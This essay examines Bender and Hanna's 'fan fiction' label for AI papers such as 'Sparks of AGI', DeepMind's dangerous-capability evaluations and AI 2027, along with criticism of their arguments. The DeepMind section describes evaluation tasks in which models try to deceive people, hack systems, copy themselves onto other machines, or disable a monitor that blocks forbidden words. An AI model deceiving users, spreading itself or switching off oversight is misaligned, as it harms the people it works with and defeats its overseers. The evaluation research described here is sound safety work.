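# "Fan fiction": Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's label for AI capability and risk papers

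## What Bender and Hanna mean by "fan fiction"

Fan fiction is fiction that uses characters and worlds someone else invented, usually written for readers who already know them. Since April 2023, the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have used the term to dismiss certain documents about what artificial intelligence can or might do. They have applied it mainly to Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" paper (2023), Google DeepMind's paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities (2024) and "AI 2027" (2025). "AI 2027" is a scenario that follows one possible future in detail to examine its consequences. The two papers concern large language models, programs such as GPT-4 or Gemini that learn from text to predict the next word or part of a word. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as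 well as people.

Bender is a professor at the University of Washington and a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the risks of large language models. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and once worked on Google's Ethical AI team. They host *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, whose name plays on a television series in which the characters heckle bad films. They began it as a live stream in August 2022 and turned it into a podcast in spring 2023, as Bender told Justin Hendrix (2025) in *Taking on the AI Con*. In a typical episode, they put a document on the screen, read passages aloud, look up the sources in its footnotes and mock it. They also read out jokes that viewers type. New episodes were still appearing in November 2026.

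The label's recorded uses run as follows:

- 7 April 2023. In episode 11, *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), Bender calls the Microsoft paper a "fan fiction novella" and in the same breath apologises for being "a little bit rude to fan fiction writers". Hanna agrees: "I know, right?"
- 24 June 2024. Hanna is away, and Bender goes through the DeepMind paper with the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib in episode 36, *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (2024). Here a viewer with the screen name Abstract Tesseract supplies the phrase: "arXiv of our own: AI hype as speculative fanfiction". The joke crosses arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, with Archive of Our Own (AO3), a large fan fiction site.
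- 21 April 2025. In episode 56, *AGI: "Imminent", "Inevitable", and Inane* (2025), the same viewer ranks AI 2027 among the worst fanfic they have ever read. Hanna protests that the comparison is unfair to AO3. Bender goes on to call the scenario "bad fan fiction".
- 5 September 2025. Bender explains the metaphor at length in the podcast's newsletter, under the title *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025).

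Their book *The AI Con* came out in May 2025, between the last two of these. The passages that reviewers quoted use the word "fantasy" instead. Publishers Weekly's *The AI Con* (2025) quotes the line that the AI project "has always been more fantasy than reality", and HASTAC's *CBR* (2026) quotes Bender and Hanna calling estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, "based in fantasy". The word implies that a claim is unreal but, unlike "fan fiction", not that it is borrowed. In April 2026, in episode 76, *There's No Ghost in the Machine* (2026), the hosts spoke fondly of fan fiction in the ordinary sense while discussing a teacher who had ChatGPT write stories for pupils. A viewer remarked that children used to call this fanfic and write it themselves.

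### The argument of September 2025

Bender's newsletter is the only known full account of what the label means. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

1. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and other "TESCREAL-ists" have laid out an imagined world.
2. The DeepMind paper and AI 2027 tell stories set in that world, and they hang together only for readers who already know it and its logic.
3. Their authors present them as original work and as non-fiction.

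Bender concludes that they are derivative storytelling "masquerading as science and/or serious policy advice". She does not mention the Microsoft paper, which was the first to be called "fan fiction". She developed the theory nearly two and a half years after that joke, with two later documents in mind, so it may not fit the Microsoft paper.

Critics use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of futurist movements. They include transhumanism (the wish to improve the human body and mind with technology), rationalism (here, the community around the website LessWrong, whose members try to reason with explicit probabilities), effective altruism (the effort to do the most good per dollar or hour) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is a standard text on how a machine far smarter than people might escape human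 control.

The newsletter does not describe this world, but episode 56 gives a fair idea of what Bender has in mind. In one passage that made her laugh, the scenario's fictional AI puts reliability ahead of speed because delaying space colonisation by a few years would lose it only a tiny fraction of the "light cone", the region of space and time that a civilisation could ever reach. She recognised this as a longtermist belief and pointed out that the writers had imagined a mind far beyond their own, then given it opinions they already held. This sharp observation is the best evidence for the first premise. The rest of the evidence is thinner, since Bender quotes nothing from Bostrom and traces no idea from his book to either document. In episode 11, when *Superintelligence* turned up in a footnote, Hanna said that they would have to read it one day, and both hosts said that they did not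 want to.

The second premise draws on how fan fiction helps its writers. They can use another author's worldbuilding and characters and concentrate on one part of the craft, because members of the fandom (the community of fans) already know the rest, but their audience is small. Bender's evidence is her own reading of both documents, which she says hit "familiar beats". Alkhatib had a similar reaction to the DeepMind paper, saying in episode 36 that its writers "almost seem to assume that we are on the same page with them". The hosts also check citations, and a literature that mostly cites itself does resemble a fandom. In episode 11, Hanna made a rough count on air and estimated that about 70 of the roughly 100 references in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 pointed to the company's own work, none of it peer-reviewed.

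Yet the same episodes contain evidence that the audience is not small. Alkhatib complained that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, had cited the DeepMind paper in *Science*, and that legislative proposals in Europe and America cited it too. While mocking AI 2027, Bender said that its authors "look pretty dang fringe" but are only a few steps from mainstream AI research. She takes this as a reason for alarm, but it also makes the documents a poor match for a genre that only insiders can follow. Either many outsiders understood them without knowing the borrowed world, or the fandom now includes much of the profession.

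The third premise contains two complaints. The one about originality is weak, because researchers state in their papers what they build on. The DeepMind abstract, which Alkhatib read out on the show, includes the words "Building on prior work". The complaint about non-fiction matters more. Google's researchers posted their paper on arXiv as a preprint, a paper made public before or without review by other researchers. Bender writes that computer scientists believe they can find scientific writing there. AI 2027 appeared as a highly polished website, which she considers "a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers". She would find both "somewhat less problematic" if they had been offered as stories in the TESCREAL world.

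This is also why Bender gave up the word "bad". She reasons that she is not a member of the fandom and so cannot say whether these papers are good or poor examples of its fiction. She proposes "dishonest or disguised fan fiction" instead. The label works as an insult because fan fiction has low standing, but both hosts like fan fiction, and the newsletter says it can be "well-crafted and joyful". The new wording criticizes how the papers are presented rather than how well they are crafted, so Bender no longer has to insult the hobby.

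But "dishonest" is a more serious charge than "bad", and Bender's own remarks count against it. In the same newsletter, she writes that AI 2027 comes from people so deep in their fandom that they "probably don't see it as such". People who sincerely mistake their fictional world for the real one are not lying about it. When Hanna compared the scenario to a pulp novel at the end of episode 56, Bender replied, "But it's earnest." Of the two new adjectives, only "disguised" is worth keeping, provided that people can disguise something without realizing it.

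### Science fiction, criti-hype and paper-shaped objects

Bender and Hanna use other insults too, and they often apply several to the same document. The differences matter because a document can deserve one and not another.

Both hosts also called AI 2027 "science fiction". Science fiction writers can invent a world from scratch and need not share anyone's creed, so the term doesn't imply borrowing. Bender holds the genre in some esteem. In episode 64, *Building Worlds Through Better Reading* (2025), three weeks after the newsletter, she said that science fiction is not about what will happen: "It's what would happen, if." That is very close to the definition of a scenario. By her account, then, an openly labelled scenario would be legitimate science fiction, so the objection has to rest on how its authors present it and what they want readers to do with it.

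Criti-hype is the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's exaggerated claims. In episode 11, Bender applied it to the part of OpenAI's safety document that reports on checks of whether GPT-4 could, in her paraphrase, "go rogue and be evil". The objection is that warning that a product may be too powerful also advertises it to customers as powerful. A newspaper columnist can write criti-hype without having heard of Bostrom. Fan fiction doesn't have to be critical, since Bender also used that label for the Microsoft paper, which is full of admiration for GPT-4 and hardly criticizes it.

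"Paper-shaped object" is Bender's phrase for a document that looks like a research paper but, in her view, does not meet the standards of one. The phrase concerns form, such as the abstract, the tables and the arXiv stamp down the left margin, so it does not apply to AI 2027, which is a website. Alkhatib explained in episode 36 that the same text published as a blog post would lack the trappings that get a document cited. Bender also uses the phrase for manuscripts that contain no futurism, such as those that hurried academics produce with text generators, as she told Hendrix.

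### Ridicule as a method

Bender and Hanna call their approach "ridicule as praxis", where praxis means theory put into action. In This Is Hell's *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back*, they explained it as pointing out that the emperor has no clothes. They said that language models are "text extrusion machines" and that laughing at them shows people that this is "not some incredible new technology". 404 Media's podcast interview with the pair is titled *Ridicule as Praxis*. *'The AI Con' should be required reading on AI fears* (2025) quotes the opening of their book *The AI Con*, where they promise analysis from their two disciplines together with "pointed humor".

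The fan fiction label is useful for this method because it leads people to ask who wrote the DeepMind paper, for which readers, and from what source material. They may then never ask whether its tests were sound, as they would if they read it as science.

The label is meant to lower a paper's standing. A journalist who thinks of a source as fan fiction will not cite it as a finding. In episode 11, Bender read from the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, called for a pause in training the largest models. The letter cited the Microsoft paper in a footnote to its claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". A paper that had not passed peer review was already being used as evidence in a public appeal, and a United States senator, Chris Murphy, was posting alarmed messages about ChatGPT. Bender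 asked for "more reporters who look at this and go well that's bullshit".

The label also lets critics dismiss a paper without rebutting it. AI 2027 invites readers to state their disagreements publicly, so that people can check years later who was right. Hanna took this as a familiar "debate me, bro" challenge and declined on the ground that every assumption in the paper might be "absolutely batshit". Bender added, "we're gonna ridicule them, is what we're gonna do." Alkhatib had expressed the underlying worry more soberly in episode 36, when he wondered whether he was falling into a trap by treating the DeepMind document "as though it is a real paper", given that people like Bender have limited time and students to advise. The worry has some merit, because a rebuttal takes longer to write than a speculation, and a long one may make its target seem more serious.

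The hosts do not stick to this refusal, though. Bender and Alkhatib went on to check the DeepMind paper's citations, prompts and error bars, and Hanna read the GPT-4 safety document closely enough to compare the model's answers before and after OpenAI's fixes. These are ordinary scholarly criticisms, and their merit does not depend on the fan fiction label.

A shared joke also gives listeners company, and does so better than a list of methodological faults. Every episode opens with the promise of "catharsis in this age of AI hype". When a viewer wrote that it was tiring to be the only voice in the room explaining that language models have no agency, Bender answered that the podcast exists partly so that such people can check in with each other before they go "back into battle". Alkhatib said that listening had been "rejuvenating".

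### Does it show that anything is false?

Calling a paper fan fiction does not settle whether its claims are true, since even a novelist can predict the future correctly. Bender's argument depends on the shared world being invented, which she assumes in the newsletter. If the ideas in Bostrom's book describe real possibilities, researchers who build on them are sharing a theory, as biologists do.

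Reading a paper as fan fiction can colour a reader's view of plain fact, as Episode 56 shows. The AI 2027 page lists self-driving cars that can navigate city streets among the things that already exist. Bender replied "I don't think so," saying that the real cars have remote monitors and that an orange cone on the hood confuses them. In April 2025, Waymo's cars were carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. The sentence she was laughing at was correct, though her qualification had a basis, because remote staff advised the cars when they got stuck.

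The hosts' side answers with an argument about the burden of proof. Alkhatib imagined asking someone whether their chair had woken up and started eating them, hearing that it hadn't, and advising them to keep an eye on it. That person would be no safer, and he would be claiming credit for a danger he had made up. The comparison works for chairs because nobody has any reason to expect trouble from one, but the two sides disagree about whether the same is true of language models.

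Bender separately argues that language models capture the form of language but have no access to meaning, which people supply when they read the output. On this view, anyone who says a model deceives or persuades is mistaking a continuation of text for an intention. In a footnote, AI 2027 tries to avoid this objection by inviting readers to take "understands" as "behaves as if it understands". Bender rejects this because a person who trusts the output is in a very different position from one who knows it is synthetic text. That difference matters for readers of chatbot answers, but it is much less clear that it matters for forecasting harm, since a program that breaks into a server has done so whether or not it understood anything. This is the real disagreement, and the label "fan fiction" does not help resolve it. If Bender is right about meaning, and if meaning is what counts, the documents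 fail for that reason and the label adds nothing to the argument.

A second difficulty is that every research field relies on shared assumptions. A linguistics paper also presumes readers who know the terms and accept some starting points, and it follows conventions just as familiar to insiders. Bender partly grants this. She said in episode 36 that there is room for abstract thought for its own sake, as long as it is kept away from regulators and from the enormous sums now going into AI. In her view, people who decline to deal with real-world context should not get to shape the real world. Alkhatib proposed something closer to a test. He thought that if the DeepMind authors had been serious, they would have split the document into four or five short papers and sent them to reviewers who could not see Google's name on them.

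That would separate a field from a fandom better than counting assumptions does. It would work less well, though, if mainstream AI research is as close to this world as the hosts complain it is, because many of the anonymous reviewers would then be fans.

Last, ridicule may work only on people who already agree. Walters (2025), in *The ouroboros of hype*, called *The AI Con* "often funny" and traced its "rollicking tone" to the podcast. The book's promotional site quotes *The Guardian* calling Bender and Hanna "refreshingly sarcastic". It also quotes the *New York Review of Books* soberly restating their case that language models neither think nor understand, which suggests that the argument can spread without the jokes. Promotional sites leave out bad reviews, and the book received some. LLRX's *Book Review* (2025) credited Bender and Hanna with identifying real problems, such as the energy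 that data centres use, but judged that the book "falls short" of an objective analysis. A hostile essay, *"The AI Con" Con*, objected that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020, and that Bender and Hanna admit to not using the technology they discuss. If so, that is a serious weakness, because satirists have to know their target well.

Stephen Marche reviewed the book for *The New York Times* together with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *How to Think About AI*. Simanaitis Says' *A.I. Primers* (2025) gives the review's headline as "A.I. Bots or Us: Who Will End Humanity First?" Hanna called the review "a really awful piece" in episode 76, while discussing a later essay by Marche in *The Guardian* that described AI "neither as an apocalypse, nor as a solution to all life's problems". Although Marche also rejects the doomers' story, the hosts spent half the episode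 making fun of him.

An anonymous Goodreads reader who "really wanted to like this book" thought that Bender and Hanna meant well but had let "ridicule as praxis" run wild. This may be the most telling complaint, because ridicule ought to win over readers this sympathetic, though one reader proves little.

The hosts can fairly reply that the podcast was never meant only to change minds. DAIR, Hanna's institute, reports more than 230,000 downloads of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, and many of those listeners may want company more than persuasion. But the newsletter's complaint is about policymakers, who are not part of that audience. Hanna told Hendrix in May 2025 that educating the public had been "very fruitful", citing readers who write in to say that the book sums up what they had been feeling all along, but that educating policymakers "has been really awful".

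## The "Sparks of AGI" paper

Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft Research posted "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" on arXiv on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the tweet announcing the paper, which Bender read out in episode 11, Bubeck said Microsoft had early access to "the marvelous #GPT4" for its work on Bing, and he ended with "time to face it, the sparks of #AGI have been ignited." Microsoft was also OpenAI's biggest investor, so it had a stake in the product. The paper described an early version of GPT-4 that outsiders never got to try.

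Researchers usually test a language model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck's team had good reason not to rely on them, because they did not know what text OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, and it might have included any published question along with its answer. They made up new tasks instead and judged the results themselves, an approach they compared to psychology. In one task, they asked for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams, and GPT-4 wrote code for a crude but recognisable one. They repeated the request over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings improved. In another task, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on them, with the bottle and the nail on top.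 In other trials, the model made mistakes on short sums and struggled with writing that needed planning ahead.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. It conceded that its approach was subjective and informal, and that it might fall short of scientific standards of evaluation. Eliza Strickland, an editor at the magazine IEEE Spectrum, wrote in *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025) that the advances Bubeck described had made him "feel" that the model had reached a new level of comprehension. The paper's method likewise relied on the researchers' own impressions to assess the model.

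### Construct validity and the bar exam

Bender's main objection in episode 11 is about measurement, not fiction. She called the paper "a whole bunch of failed science that fails because there's no construct validity". A test has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. She said Bubeck's team had offered their evaluations as signs of intelligence without defining intelligence or explaining why the evaluations would be good tests of it in a language model.

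Bender's example was the bar exam, which American lawyers generally have to pass before they can practise. OpenAI had just advertised GPT-4's high score on a simulated version. Examiners use the exam to check whether candidates have the knowledge they will need at work. Bender acknowledged that how well it does this for humans is debatable, but she said nobody had shown that a language model's score corresponds to anything valuable or interesting.

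A person who can answer the exam questions can usually also do much that the exam doesn't test, such as following a client's muddled story or noticing that a document is missing. Employers count on those abilities coming together. A program might answer every question and be able to do none of the rest, so an employer could infer much less from the same score.

The unicorn drawing has the same problem. It is decent evidence that GPT-4 could connect the parts of an animal to shapes and coordinates. To treat it as evidence of *general* intelligence, we would also need to know which other abilities come with that one, and "Sparks of AGI" did not establish this. Inventing new tasks was worthwhile because it made it less likely that GPT-4 was repeating a memorised answer, but success on a new task can still be a poor guide to other abilities.

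Bender did not discuss the unicorn, the eggs or any other task in the paper. She told her and Hanna's listeners that she had not read all 154 pages, and said of the large chunks of GPT-4 output that she was "surely not going to waste my time" on them. She had skimmed the paper and looked more closely at its opening and at a section near the end on the effects on society. This does not undermine her objection, which is to inferring intelligence from any such task. But it meant that she did not address the paper's attempt to rule out memorisation or its admission that the method was informal. "Sparks of AGI" had partly conceded her point before drawing its conclusion anyway.

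### The 1994 editorial

"Sparks of AGI" gives a definition of intelligence, and Bender traced its citation to "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote and 52 researchers signed. *The Wall Street Journal* published it in December 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray about IQ and social class that included claims about racial differences.

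The psychologists were defending the science behind *The Bell Curve*, though from the first lines Bender had hoped they were disowning the book. She read out passages in which they denied that intelligence tests are biased against Black Americans and placed the average scores of Jews and East Asians above those of white people, and those of Black and Hispanic people below. She called this "flat out racism". She told listeners that she had not read the book itself.

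"Sparks of AGI" took its definition of intelligence from the editorial: a list of abilities that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. Someone can use that list while rejecting everything the signatories said about race, and the definition's origin doesn't make GPT-4's stacking plan any better or worse.

Hanna and Bender later made a stronger argument. In episode 69, recorded in December 2025, they said the problem is ranking minds on a single scale, whatever the personal views of the people who built the scale. This argument bears on the paper because Bubeck's team wrote that GPT-4 had more general intelligence than earlier models, a comparison that requires a scale.

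In episode 11 Bender also said that "if you scratch an AI practitioner, you find a racist". One citation cannot support that. In the same conversation, Hanna gave a kinder and more likely explanation. She thought that computer scientists borrow whatever looks measurable and scientific from neighbouring fields, often out of convenience and without being committed to the ideas behind it. By December 2025 Bender was saying something similar about Bubeck's team, that they had pulled in the editorial but "didn't read the second page of it".

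"Sparks of AGI" may have dropped its reference to the editorial. Hanna recalled in episode 69 that the paper had cited it directly until, "I believe", Bender pointed out the problem on social media. If Hanna's memory is right, the criticism was taken seriously enough to prompt a change. Removing the citation would not have answered the question about construct validity, though, since a paper that reports signs of intelligence still has to say what would count as one.

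### How the paper became evidence

Bender used the label again later in episode 11, when she reached the pause letter's footnote on "human-competitive" systems, which cited the Microsoft paper. She called the paper "that ridiculous non-peer-reviewed um fan fiction novella". The footnote's only other source was OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4, which she found just as vague. On this point, the letter's appeal to governments therefore relied on documents from OpenAI, which made the model, and Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI.

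Bender also had a personal grievance. The letter opened with a warning about "human-competitive intelligence" and cited "Stochastic Parrots", which she had co-written, first among the research supporting it. Bender said the paper was about large language models and made no claim about human-competitive intelligence. Seeing her work cited for a view she rejects gave her good reason to distrust the letter's other footnotes.

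Six months later, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in the magazine *Noema* that AGI "is already here". They linked to the Microsoft paper in their first sentence, but their claim was bolder because it dropped the paper's qualifier, "early (yet still incomplete)". Bender and Hanna (2023) replied in *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, using an argument from a paper they had written with the computer scientist Deborah Raji. They argued that developers treat benchmarks as tests of general ability, but a benchmark is a selection of tasks, and no selection can represent everything.

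Taken strictly, that argument would make it impossible to show generality in anyone, including people, because every exam tests only a selection of abilities. The argument is stronger when combined with the point about the bar exam. We know from long experience what else a person who passes a given test can do, but in 2023 hardly anyone had such experience with GPT-4.

The hosts also argued that answering questions, summarising and telling stories are really one task, continuing a string of text, which people interpret in different ways. This seems to me the weakest of their arguments on the subject if it is meant as a case against generality, because a single procedure that can do all those jobs is close to what most people mean by "general".

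Bender never explained in episode 11 why "fan fiction" was the right term, and the theory she published in 2025 does little to explain it. The borrowing she found in the Microsoft paper was from psychologists. She pointed to Bostrom's book in the footnotes of OpenAI's safety document and of the pause letter, but not in this paper. The label does fit in a looser sense, which she did not mention. Fans write admiringly about characters that someone else created, and Microsoft's researchers wrote 154 mostly admiring pages about OpenAI's model. The charge of disguise fits less well, because "Sparks of AGI" acknowledges in its text that its method was informal, though someone who saw only the title or the tweet would not have known that.

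### Bender and Bubeck on stage

Bender and Bubeck debated on 25 March 2025 at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California, with Strickland as moderator. Bubeck had by then left Microsoft for OpenAI. Bender argued that language models do not understand, and Bubeck argued that they do.

Bender repeated her argument about form and meaning. According to the summary in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said that human understanding draws on context and cues from the speaker as well as words. She said the claim that machines understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that the data needed to check it must not be hidden. If nobody outside the company knows what a model was trained on, a good answer may show only how closely it has modelled its training text.

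Bubeck conceded more than his side of the motion required. He agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding. He said that one can judge it only by interacting with a system and probing how deep it goes, and that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". "Sparks of AGI" had used this method in 2023, and here he defended it as a principle. This puts him surprisingly close to Bender, who thinks that the understanding is *entirely* the beholder's. If they both look to the person using the system, more probing will not settle which of them is right.

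He then suggested that people ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand something, instead of whether the chatbot had understood it. That is a sensible question for a user, but it doesn't distinguish a chatbot from a textbook, which can also help people understand things.

Bubeck thought it plausible that researchers would achieve AGI, while Bender objected to people assuming that it lies ahead. She returned to testing when Strickland raised ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that some people treat as a measure of AGI. Bender said that a benchmark always leaves out the "whole wide world" beyond it, and that we measure people's understanding with licensing and academic exams, not benchmarks. Bubeck agreed "to some extent", in the museum's words. He closed by calling the models both parrot and spark, and said the balance was shifting.

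These replies address criticism of how researchers test models and what they infer from the results. In the museum's summary of the debate, neither speaker mentions "fan fiction", so the summary includes no reply from Bubeck to the label itself.

### Mathematics in 2026

Bubeck, who now heads OpenAI's mathematical research, told the museum audience that models had advanced from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone. He also predicted that people would not accept a mathematical breakthrough by a language model until they could fully understand it.

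In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced AI-generated solutions to ten hard open problems. Hanna and Bender (2026) discussed the news on 10 August in *Working 9 to Hype*, using a *Scientific American* article whose headline accused the company of research misconduct. In the article, Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that OpenAI was "running roughshod over the work of others". According to Bender, the company had said that nobody had made progress on these problems for a decade, but its solutions combined recent work by people it did not cite. Hanna was glad to see mathematicians publicly criticizing this. Bender recommended the Leiden Declaration, in which mathematicians set out how their field does research and what they expect of AI in it.

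A month later, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of producing a rival proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, after learning of his project. According to *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* (Loupia, 2026), Bubeck then allegedly demanded that Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, be removed from the list of authors. The hosts put Buckmaster's statement on their programme for 8 September. In the notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), they described the statement as being about "OpenAI trying to take credit for his work" and beside it linked to Bender's debate with Bubeck.

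In August the hosts complained about missing credit, and they may well be right, but they did not say that the proofs were wrong. The missing citations fit Bender's view of language models, since a system that recombines human text will naturally assemble solutions from other people's papers. Yet a good share of human mathematics also combines two recent results in a way nobody had tried. OpenAI could owe other mathematicians a citation and still have a machine that solves open problems.

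Far larger results followed on 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems, of which the model fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. For 42% of the 372 problems, there was a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics. Bender and Hanna did not list the release among the topics in their notes to the episodes they recorded on 2 and 16 November.

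Later systems are therefore highly capable, at least in mathematics. The objection about construct validity doesn't apply here, because a theorem that settles an open problem is what mathematicians wanted, not a proxy for a hidden quality.

Lean also complicates Bender's argument about form and meaning. She holds that a model's output makes sense only because a reader supplies the sense. But Lean checks a proof by form alone, so the proof passes or fails without anyone reading it. One can accept everything Bender says about how language models work and still conclude that form alone can achieve a great deal in this field. People still supply meaning when they pose the problem, confirm that the formal statement matches it, and try to learn from the answer.

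Many mathematicians care most about that last step. In September, a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, 25 winners of the Fields Medal described a "severe misalignment" between their discipline and the technology industry, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but called solutions a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Their complaint about measurement is much like Bender's, though they do not doubt the results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more cheerful about the October release. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he knew of no direct practical use for any of it but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them. Bubeck's prediction has therefore held only in part. Aaronson praised the "clever new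 ideas" in these papers within three days of the release, before mathematicians had time to understand them all.

None of this shows that the 2023 tests found general intelligence in GPT-4. The October model is a different system, more than three years newer, and it succeeded in one subject. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote the next day in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system could be a real step towards AGI or "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". He could not tell which, because OpenAI had published too little about its methods. Bubeck's team had a similar problem in 2023, when they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

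The paper's title can also be read as a forecast, since sparks come before a fire. Readers who took it to mean that much more progress was coming have so far been closer to the truth than those who read the paper as fan fiction. But later progress doesn't make the paper a better measurement of GPT-4, because a forecast can come true even if the evidence offered for it was poor.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, tried to supply the missing scale. They defined AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, adapted psychologists' tests to ten areas of ability, and gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and its successor GPT-5 57%. Hanna and Bender spent episode 69 on this paper. Bender asked "Percent of what?" and repeated that researchers who apply a human test to machines have to validate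 it again. Hanna found that John Carroll, one of the psychologists whose theory the scale rests on, had signed the 1994 editorial. Even if one accepts the scale, 27% is far from AGI, though Bubeck's team could reply that an early and incomplete version ought to score about that.

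## Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities

A year after Microsoft's researchers looked for general intelligence in GPT-4, Google's researchers tested their own company's models for something narrower. In March 2024 Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind and 26 co-authors posted "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities" on arXiv. They wanted to know whether Gemini 1.0 could do particular things that might lead to serious harm, such as hacking or deceiving people. Researchers call a test of this kind a dangerous capability evaluation. The paper covers four areas:

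- Persuasion and deception. Paid participants chatted with a model that tried to win their trust, talk them into something or convince them of a falsehood. After role-playing a reunion of old friends with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest version, 69% said they felt a personal connection with it.
- Cybersecurity. The model tried to break into practice systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ultra solved three of Google's 13 in-house challenges and none of another 13 from the training site Hack The Box.
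- Self-proliferation, meaning the ability to set up copies of itself on other machines and get the resources to keep them running. Ultra finished none of ten tasks, though it completed 16 of the 45 steps that made them up.
- Self-reasoning, meaning the ability to work out facts about itself and act on them. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about the tests, Phuong gave the example of a model that has to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocks swear words. It succeeds only if it realises this and disables the monitor.

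The scores above are from *Gemma 2* (2024), a Google report from later that year that compares several models on the same tests. Phuong's team reported that they did "not find evidence of strong dangerous capabilities" but did see "early warning signs". They also hired eight professional forecasters to predict when later models would pass the tests. Listwan (2024) reports in *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril* that the combined forecast gave better than even odds that some AI system would solve all the in-house hacking challenges by the end of 2025.

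Bender and Alkhatib went through the paper in episode 36 of Bender and Hanna's podcast, where a viewer made the "arXiv of our own" pun.

### The charity task

Alkhatib was especially scornful of one persuasion test. He said the paper's introduction was about grave dangers, but the first item in its summary table was getting a person to give £20 to a charity that wasn't even fraudulent.

Google's testers first told each participant that they would receive a £20 bonus and could donate part of it to charity. The participant then talked with a chatbot that tried to get them to donate as much as possible, and afterwards said how much they would donate. A comparison group chose an amount without talking to a chatbot first. Google recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. *Gemma 2* gives a sample size of 100 for two companion tests but doesn't give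 one for this test.

The p-values in this table are approximate calculations from Google's published intervals, assuming different people in each group.

| Condition | Mean donation | 95% confidence interval | p-value against no chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | £2.61 | £1.91 to £3.31 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | £4.10 | £3.20 to £5.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | £3.15 | £2.16 to £4.14 | 0.38 |
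| Gemini 1.5 Pro | £3.45 | £2.41 to £4.49 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 | £3.72 | £2.65 to £4.79 | 0.09 |

The original paper has a similar chart for the Gemini 1.0 models, with Pro highest at about £4. Phuong's team wrote that the chatbots had a small positive effect. Alkhatib said the team could not conclude this because the confidence intervals overlapped, and he called it a mistake in "stats 101".

The mistake was Alkhatib's, although it is a common one. Suppose two groups have means of 10 and 13, each with a standard error of 1 (a measure of how far a sample's mean is likely to be from the true one). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, so the intervals run from 8.04 to 11.96 and from 11.04 to 14.96, and they overlap. But the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. This is less than the sum of the two standard errors because both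 samples are unlikely to stray far in opposite directions at once. The difference of 3 is 2.12 times this standard error (z = 2.12). If the true means were equal, a gap at least this large would occur only about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03), which meets the usual 5% threshold for significance. Under Alkhatib's rule that the intervals must not overlap, the gap would have to be 3.92, although 2.77 is enough.

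The rule holds in one direction, since intervals that don't overlap do indicate a reliable difference. Alkhatib also told listeners that the middle of an interval deserves no more weight than the rest, but the data fit values near the middle much better than values near the ends.

In Google's figures, the intervals for Gemini 1.0 Pro and for no chatbot overlap by 11 pence, but the difference of £1.49 still gives z = 2.56. The p-value is about 0.04 even after multiplying it by four, a standard precaution when comparing four models with one baseline. So "a small positive effect" is justified for Pro, but not for Ultra, whose result could easily be chance. Google's later paper *Gemma 2* reports "no significant difference" between any of the models and the baseline, without naming a test. This agrees with Alkhatib's conclusion, and may rest on the same mistake of assuming that overlapping intervals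 mean a difference isn't significant.

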